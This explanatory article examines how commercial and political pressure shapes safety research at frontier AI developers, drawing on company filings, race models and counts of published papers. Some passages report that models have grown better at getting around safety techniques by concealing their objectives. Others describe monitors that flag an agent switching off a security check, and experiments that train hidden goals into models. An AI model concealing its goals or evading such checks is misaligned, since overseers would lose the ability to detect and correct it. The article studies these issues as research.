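# Does AI safety research give way to commercial and political pressure, and how do developers handle the tension?

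## What safety research competes with inside an AI company

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They earn money from their models and also employ people to do safety research, which is work meant to find or reduce harm from AI systems, whether or not it improves a product. Safety research competes with commercial work for staff, chips and time, and people inside and outside the companies disagree about how often the research loses when the two conflict.

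The companies acknowledge the tension. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with a focus on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for the same investors that the company must address the risks carefully while keeping "a viable business at the same time" (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*).

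### The main kinds of safety research

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In one type of experiment, researchers deliberately train a hidden goal into a model that no customer will use, then test whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. If the colleagues fail, they would probably also miss a goal that arose by accident. Other alignment research reaches customers. Training on human ratings, in which people pick the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, grew partly out of alignment research and is now a standard step in building a chatbot that follows instructions.

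Product safety deals with systems that are on sale or about to be. A typical example is a filter, a small model that reads each request and blocks the answer when somebody wants help with, say, a phishing campaign. Customers notice this kind of safety work more than any other, whether it fails and the chatbot does something harmful in public or it is too strict and the chatbot refuses a reasonable request.

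Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Before a launch, testers might connect the model to a mock company network and count how many machines it breaks into without help. Monitoring means watching a model while it works. For example, a second model reads the log of an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) and alerts a person if the agent has switched off a security check. Developers also need monitoring during internal deployment, when the company uses a model itself, before or without releasing it publicly. Customers rarely see evaluation or monitoring unless a bad result holds back a model they are waiting for.

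The categories overlap, so any claim about a company's safety spending depends on what the company counts as safety. A developer that counts its filters and abuse-detection staff can report a far larger safety effort than one that counts only alignment research, even if their payrolls are identical.

### What the work competes for

Safety research competes most visibly for staff. An engineer who can design a good alignment experiment can usually also make a model more capable, so managers of safety and capabilities work want the same people. Safety research also competes for compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. A safety experiment that retrains a large model takes up chips that could otherwise be used to train the next product or serve paying customers.

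Staff and compute are also becoming partly interchangeable. In the passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Where models do much of the work, the amount of safety research depends less on how many people a company hires and more on how much compute it gives the models. Anthropic also warned that a misaligned model used internally could undermine the research it is helping to carry out.

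Time before a launch is scarce because testers cannot finish evaluating a model until it is nearly complete, since further training can change the results. Their work therefore falls in the weeks when a delay is most awkward. Testing is also getting harder. Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that models now disclose less about how they reach their answers, and that the thousands of partly autonomous agents in use will make real-time review extremely difficult. The same amount of testing time may therefore establish less about a model in 2026 than it did about its simpler predecessors.

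Researchers also need permission to publish. Outsiders can check and reuse a result only if they can read it. The company may have good reason to refuse, since a paper can reveal a method to rivals or a weakness to attackers. It may also want to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company refused for security reasons or to protect its reputation.

Safety staff can report a danger without having the authority to delay a release, and the person who has that authority may also answer for revenue. Developers have tried to settle such conflicts in advance with a safety framework, a published policy that lists which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as the point at which a model gives a novice substantial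 help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer is supposed to add protections, such as stricter filters or better security against theft of the model, before going further. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Because these are company policies, each company can revise its own.

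### Four ways of giving way

"Safety loses out" can mean that the research gets fewer resources or less time, that managers steer it to other questions, or that executives overrule its findings. A company may do one of these without the others. For example, it could double its safety budget in the same year that it releases a model over its testers' objections, and critics and defenders could then both cite accurate facts about it.

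Showing that safety research has lost resources requires several years of data on its staff and compute, compared with the size of the whole company. A single year's budget or the departure of one well-known researcher is weak evidence. If a safety team stays at 50 people while the company grows from 1,000 to 5,000, its share of the staff falls from 5% to 1%. Whether that matters depends on whether the safety problem grows with the company, which is disputed. Headcount is also becoming a less reliable measure as models take over part of the research.

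Steering moves safety research to different topics without changing total spending on it. If a manager moves ten researchers from searching for hidden goals in models to reducing needless refusals, both projects count as safety research, but the company learns less about hidden goals. Detecting such a shift requires a record of projects over time. Published papers supply part of that record, but the company decides which papers appear. Topics can also change for scientific reasons, since researchers may have answered the old question or a new model may have made another question more urgent.

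Evidence that safety testing lost time includes the dates when testers received the model and when it launched, and whether customers got the version that was tested. A short interval doesn't prove carelessness, because automated tests run quickly and a model that differs little from the last one needs less scrutiny. A list of tests that staff planned and then dropped would be much stronger evidence.

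An overruled finding is the hardest to detect. If testers report that a safeguard is too weak and executives launch anyway, the public sees the same launch it would have seen if the testers had found nothing. Evidence has to come from internal documents, court testimony or employees willing to speak, and the company will often contest it. A researcher who is overruled has not necessarily been silenced, because competent people disagree about risk and executives may have considered the finding and honestly judged it wrong. It helps to know who made the decision, what reasons they gave, and whether those reasons concerned the finding or only the launch date.

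### The money at stake

Goldman Sachs expects spending on scaling AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years, a figure Mills cited in September 2026. Mills argues that frontier developers will have to earn a profit on that investment, which means outpacing their competitors. The figure is a broad forecast, so the companies' signed contracts give a firmer idea of the pressure on each of them.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year on average. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for the compute it has already ordered.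 So far it has grown very fast, with third-quarter revenue rising from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI is under more financial pressure. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. One source said this was 20% below target. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. Citing the same newspaper, 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade.

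Insiders blamed the flat revenue on the weak debut of one model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same slowdown. Because so much can depend on one release, executives have a motive to hurry the next model, but they also have a motive not to ship it before it is ready. It is unclear from this episode which motive will prevail.

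Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is short of cash today, although Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the AI giants need more investment because revenue is not keeping pace with spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an AI commentator's close reading of the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion at the end of September. The pressure comes mostly from what the companies have promised to buy and what investors expect of them. Either company has the money to test a model for another month, but the delay would sacrifice growth that customers and shareholders are waiting for, and might let a rival get ahead.

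Stock market listings raise those expectations. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Mills points out that companies with such valuations face pressure to justify them by continuing to offer better models. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as showing that it was unwilling to slow development unless the whole industry did so too. That is one critic's interpretation of a document meant to sell shares, and a company writing for investors might promise less than it would do.

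OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety, calling September 2026 "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives find distant catastrophe easier to discuss than present problems. By December OpenAI had also cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, because investors showed less interest than it had expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Altman's explanation may be sincere, but a company with disappointing sales would have had reason to wait anyway, so the delay is weak evidence that safety came first.

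Frontier developers compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes for less than the developers charge for their services. Mills notes that some people also consider these models safer. Filters and monitoring add to the cost of every answer a frontier developer sells, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

Some financial pressure favours safety. Companies may face civil or criminal liability if their products cause harm, and Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders who believe that warning have a financial reason to want careful testing.

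Governments are large customers with their own demands. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI announced a deal within hours to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic also gained from the refusal, rising to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days that followed.

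## The view that competition squeezes safety out

People who hold this view argue that every frontier developer would prefer a slower, safer race, but that none gains by slowing down alone, because its rivals would pass it and the danger would remain. This argument does not depend on executives being careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race to build it would then leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research.

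The companies' leaders have made statements consistent with this view. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A chief executive's call for slower development is therefore weak evidence that the company would give anything up to achieve it.

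Most of the formal support for the view comes from race models, which are mathematical models of rivals who gain from finishing first and share the risk of rushing. These models show what companies would do if they faced certain incentives, but they don't establish whether companies do face them. The answers below depend heavily on whether they do.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c (its skill at building the system), and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with s = 0.6 has a 60% chance of a working system and a 40% chance of causing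 a disaster.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. It therefore does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know it, and enmity is full. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.3, its capability minus its safety. The follower could then cut its own safety to 0.1, score 0.4 and win. It would have only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster, but losing is worth nothing to it, so it would take the risk. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3. It then scores 0.5, which the follower cannot beat even with no precautions, so the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

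In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example fell to 0.5, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it would value the leader's success half as much as its own. Doubling the lead to 0.6 at full enmity would also allow a safety level of 0.6. This effect of a larger lead is one starting point for the argument that careful developers should stay at the frontier.

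Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over many possible races, solving each for its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely and enmity is full, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chances fall to 50% and 80%. In this model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions.

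The danger shrinks when skill matters much more than haste, because teams then gain little by skipping precautions. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes precautions.

### Adding companies to the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger part of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

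Their model also has a critical number of companies above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the companies race anyway. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. By this reasoning, an executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such an executive might ask for regulation out of self-interest, because limits on everyone would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

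In the model, giving every company more resources always speeds up AI's arrival, but the effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. With few competitors, the companies use some of the extra resources for safety and the risk can fall, but with many, it rises. The model therefore doesn't support the general claim that restricting the industry's compute makes it safer.

One finding is that a company can gain by slowing alone if it can commit credibly to a slower, safer course. Its competitors should respond by slowing too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible, because a company that only announces restraint can resume racing later.

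### What makes companies race so fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each incentive contributes. His model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each devote 5% of their compute to safety research, choose how much to devote to capability research, and use the rest to serve customers.

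The danger at any moment is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if none had happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of moving quickly to models whose properties nobody yet knows. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

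Slowing down gives researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the world exposed to each level for longer. Gan asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it, and breaks the answer into three parts:

- **Discounting.** Profits that arrive a month later are worth slightly less. This alone would require a month of delay to cut total hazard by 0.25%, meaning by 0.0025.
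- **The hazard externality.** A catastrophe at one company would ruin all three, but each company counts only its own loss. With three companies this adds 0.5 percentage points to the requirement.
- **The contest for the prize.** Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of leading the market. In the model, a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning. This adds 7.5 points.

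A racing company therefore accepts a month of delay only if it cuts hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the requirement under a common rule. A common rule here means one research share that binds every company and maximises their joint value. It removes the contest, because somebody wins the prize whatever the pace, and it counts the whole danger. Gan's calculations give these results when companies spend 5% of compute on safety:

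| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by no more than 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
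| Four companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race only from 75% to 53.6%. This is partly because the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, and partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that five times the safety compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. Under a common rule, the chance is 4.1% with the same 25% safety share and 5.8% with only 5%, so nearly all the improvement comes from the slower pace.

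One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three drops to 0.06% research, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that rivals can slow in response to restraint, but only if the cut is large. In his main case, a slight slowdown leaves their pace unchanged. For the same reason, he expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

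All these figures rest on assumed inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies devote half their compute to capability research, then set the strength of the contest to make the model produce that behaviour. The contest's dominance is therefore partly a result of his assumptions. He can fairly conclude that discounting and the hazard externality alone could not explain such fast racing if the danger were that high.

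If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and the contest between companies accounts on average for less than half of the difference. When the full-speed chance is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push companies past the 50% research share without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability in his model should be higher because it applies only to a full-speed takeoff. Delay helps only if safety researchers learn something during it. Otherwise, extra months would only prolong exposure to the risk, and companies would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

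### When two rivals would both pause

In the models described so far, each company chooses its strategy once. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits, and that risk does not fall the further it goes above the threshold.

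A company that keeps to the threshold gives up some growth in profit. How much it gives up depends on its rival. If both slow down, each loses the growth they would have had by advancing together. If only one slows, it loses more, because the other pulls ahead and takes business from it. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

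- If the hazard is lower than the loss from slowing together, the companies race. Lasting restraint between companies that start level at the threshold is not an equilibrium.
- If the hazard lies between the two losses, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Each company will hold back if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects a race.
- If the hazard is higher than the loss from slowing alone, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company does better to slow down even against a rival that never does.

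The two losses are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed at which safety advances, with the companies' top speed set at 1. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In a worked example with a hazard of 0.9, a company with a small lead faces a rival determined to race. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of only about 1.5%.

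So the claim that no company gains by slowing down alone is true in the first two cases and false in the third. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, and Fudenberg and Koh's result shows why such estimates matter. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to defect whatever the other does, but in the middle case the best choice depends on what the other company will do, so assurances between rivals could be enough to stop a race.

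Two conditions make restraint harder. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth while leaving both companies exposed. Secrecy is the second condition, because a company that can develop models internally for some time before its rival sees them can build a lead that the rival cannot quickly erase. At intermediate levels of danger, companies hold back only if the rival sees new models after a short delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside group such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, could shorten the delay by tracking companies' internal progress.

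This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. Rivals in the two models can respond to information in different ways. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so news of a close rival can only make them cut back. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can punish a rival for breaking a truce, but only if they can see the breach. Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in his model the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. He presents this as an ideal case because real publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals.

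*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the shared harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' decisions, so fear of it restrains nobody. The harm can cancel out only if it is the same whichever choice a company makes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause reduces the danger, so the harm still affects companies' decisions.

### Experiments with people and language models

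In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a racing game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in the round, whatever the opponent did. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2.

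The winner of a race could still suffer a setback and lose all earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. Losers faced no such risk.

Neither of the researchers' main predictions held up. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both the 60% and the 90% maximum, a negligible difference (a standardised effect of 0.03). Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. In the 10% condition, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The differences from the other two conditions were statistically significant but modest (standardised effects of 0.34 and 0.32).

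The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Some of this difference may reflect pairs that were more aggressive throughout. In another regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, players who had just chosen Safe had only about a third higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

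The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so. The effect of position is hard to separate from that of past behaviour in this game, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

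The experiment's main limitation for the wider argument is that it had no group that developed without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. It also left out shared danger, since a setback hurt only the winner. It does suggest that one player's haste can lead another to rush, as one would expect from the race models.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Human players varied widely from one another, while most models kept to a narrow range of strategies.

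The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. In some tests, changing which letter stood for Safe altered its choices.

In races with three to five players, the share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but it did so more often when leading if the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. Their results give reason not to use simulated players as stand-ins for companies, and they neither strengthen nor weaken the case that real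 competition squeezes safety out.

### Where the conclusions depend on the assumptions

The models differ on how competition squeezes safety out. In Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models, companies choose to do less safety work. Gan holds the safety share constant in each race, and Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance at a rate that companies do not control. The results of these last two models concern capability outrunning safety research, which could happen even at a company that never cut its safety team's staff or chips.

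Armstrong and colleagues assume the conflict in their score, c − s, where each unit of safety takes away a full unit of speed. If it took away only half a unit, the leader in the example above could keep its lead with a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If safety didn't reduce speed at all, there would be no conflict. Some safety work, such as training on human ratings, has improved products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety in general is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It also argues that AI companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, where the benefit is distant and the race for market share is immediate. Competition should therefore mainly reduce work such as the search for hidden goals, which slows a release without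 giving buyers anything they can see.

Customers are almost absent from the models. In Gan's model, companies earn nothing from serving customers, so when he requires them to use 25% of their compute for safety, they stop serving customers and put the remaining 75% into capability research. A company with Anthropic's computing bills could not do that. If it had to keep enough compute to serve its customers, it could not speed up its research as much, and the safety requirement would probably lower the risk by more than Gan calculates. But customers also reward whoever releases the better model first, which would add pressure to speed up. Gan acknowledges that revenue from services could change both the speed of the race and its effect on welfare.

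Adding companies does not always reduce safety in these models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, whereas in Gan's model each newcomer brings its own compute. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, Gan finds that individual companies may race less hard as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. In Armstrong's model, more teams can even lower the risk. When skill matters far more than haste and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With capabilities spread between 0 and 10 and full enmity, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

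## The view that safety research survives but turns toward what sells

In the race models, safety research is a single quantity. Other critics are more concerned with what the research is about. They argue that commercial pressure leaves the amount of safety research roughly the same, or even lets it grow, but moves it toward questions whose answers help sell a model and away from those whose answers could hurt sales.

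### How pressure could choose the questions

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three commercial reasons to fund a safety project: it may improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its product more useful. A manager with limited compute would favour projects that do at least one of these soon. Training a chatbot not to insult people does all three. Research on stopping models from seeking power does little for a company's reputation today, and it could make a model worse at tasks that require persistent planning, such as running a supply chain.

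A company can help a launch by publishing tests that its model passed, but a failed test would embarrass it. Delaney and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Outside testers who depend on the companies for work may have the same reason.

Research on customers can create legal risks for a company. If a company studied its chat logs and found that some teenagers were becoming dependent on its chatbot, lawyers suing the company would want that study. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that such risks discourage companies from investigating or publicising the harm their products do. They point to lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. They infer the motive from the companies'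 incentives, not from records of projects that managers refused. The law can also encourage research, since a company that must prove its model does not discriminate has to do some research on discrimination.

Outsiders can't easily do the missing studies because the companies hold the usage data. University researchers rely on press reports of incidents and on old or heavily aggregated collections of chats. Even the companies' own studies can be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that built its models into their own products.

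### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, to see which topics the companies favoured. Improving the use of human feedback in training accounted for 39%. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its answers, accounted for 24%. Only one paper concerned "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. No paper dealt with the dangers of many AI systems interacting, or with controlling a model that may already be misaligned.

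The largest category, research on human feedback, fits the commercial explanation because human feedback makes chatbots more useful. Interpretability fits less well, since Delaney and colleagues expected it to impress few customers and to improve products only indirectly. They suggested that its popularity might reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* also notes that such counts are crude, because they ignore each paper's quality and miss useful work that never becomes a paper.

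Strauss and colleagues widened the search to include policy research and research on products already in use. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a keyword search to find possible safety and reliability papers, then had a language model check the titles and abstracts. This left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories. The researchers split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

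Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, mostly before release. They also found that work on ethics and bias declined at the companies, and they say that only academic researchers now give it attention. Safety and reliability still made up a larger share of the companies' generative-AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), which supports the premise that pressure has not eliminated safety research.

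A separate keyword search covered high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. After the adjustment for authorship, these topics appeared in 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578). Both percentages are shares of all generative-AI papers, not of safety papers alone. Neither group published anything on addiction or on forming relationships with chatbots.

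The individual topics support the commercial explanation better than the totals do. Companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, and universities published 28, but accuracy made up about twice as large a share of company research. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. Wrong answers and faulty code directly harm paying customers, while misinformation often harms people who never bought the product.

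These numbers are rough. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients or diagnoses. Google's papers make up almost two-thirds of the company total, so the 4% reflects Google's research much more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Counts that reach 2025 and 2026

The newer counts mostly cover conferences, where company researchers are a minority. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports the results of using a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except the last conference of 2026. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Control had nine papers and model organisms had five, so both were still rare at conferences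 two years after Delaney and colleagues found almost nothing on them. The count excludes much safety research that appears only in reports and blog posts.

Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 of these safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. The rising share therefore shows that the field is growing, but it is weak evidence of what company managers choose to fund.

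*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, safety research made up 6.4% of accepted papers, overtaking AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, at 6.0%. The ethics share had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, so ethics research grew roughly as fast as the conferences, but safety research grew faster. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. The 11% partly reflects Silva and Oduro's definitions, which placed most work on discrimination under ethics and did not count a mention of catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people.

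In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that accompanied seven leading series of American and Chinese models from 2022 to 2025. The documents steadily covered discrimination, harmful content and malicious use, but contained little about addiction or deskilling (losing skills that people stop practising because AI does the work). Conference research had a similar gap, with 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealing with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The companies' documents kept covering discrimination, so the fall in their published work on bias doesn't necessarily mean they stopped testing for it.

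Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, compared companies directly by using a language model to sort the titles of publications that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed on their websites up to 2025. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Commenters on Finke's cross-post found serious problems with the comparison. It left out posts that appeared only on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and Google DeepMind's total included a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots. One commenter added that companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can calculate the true safety share from public papers.

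### Human feedback as safety research and product development

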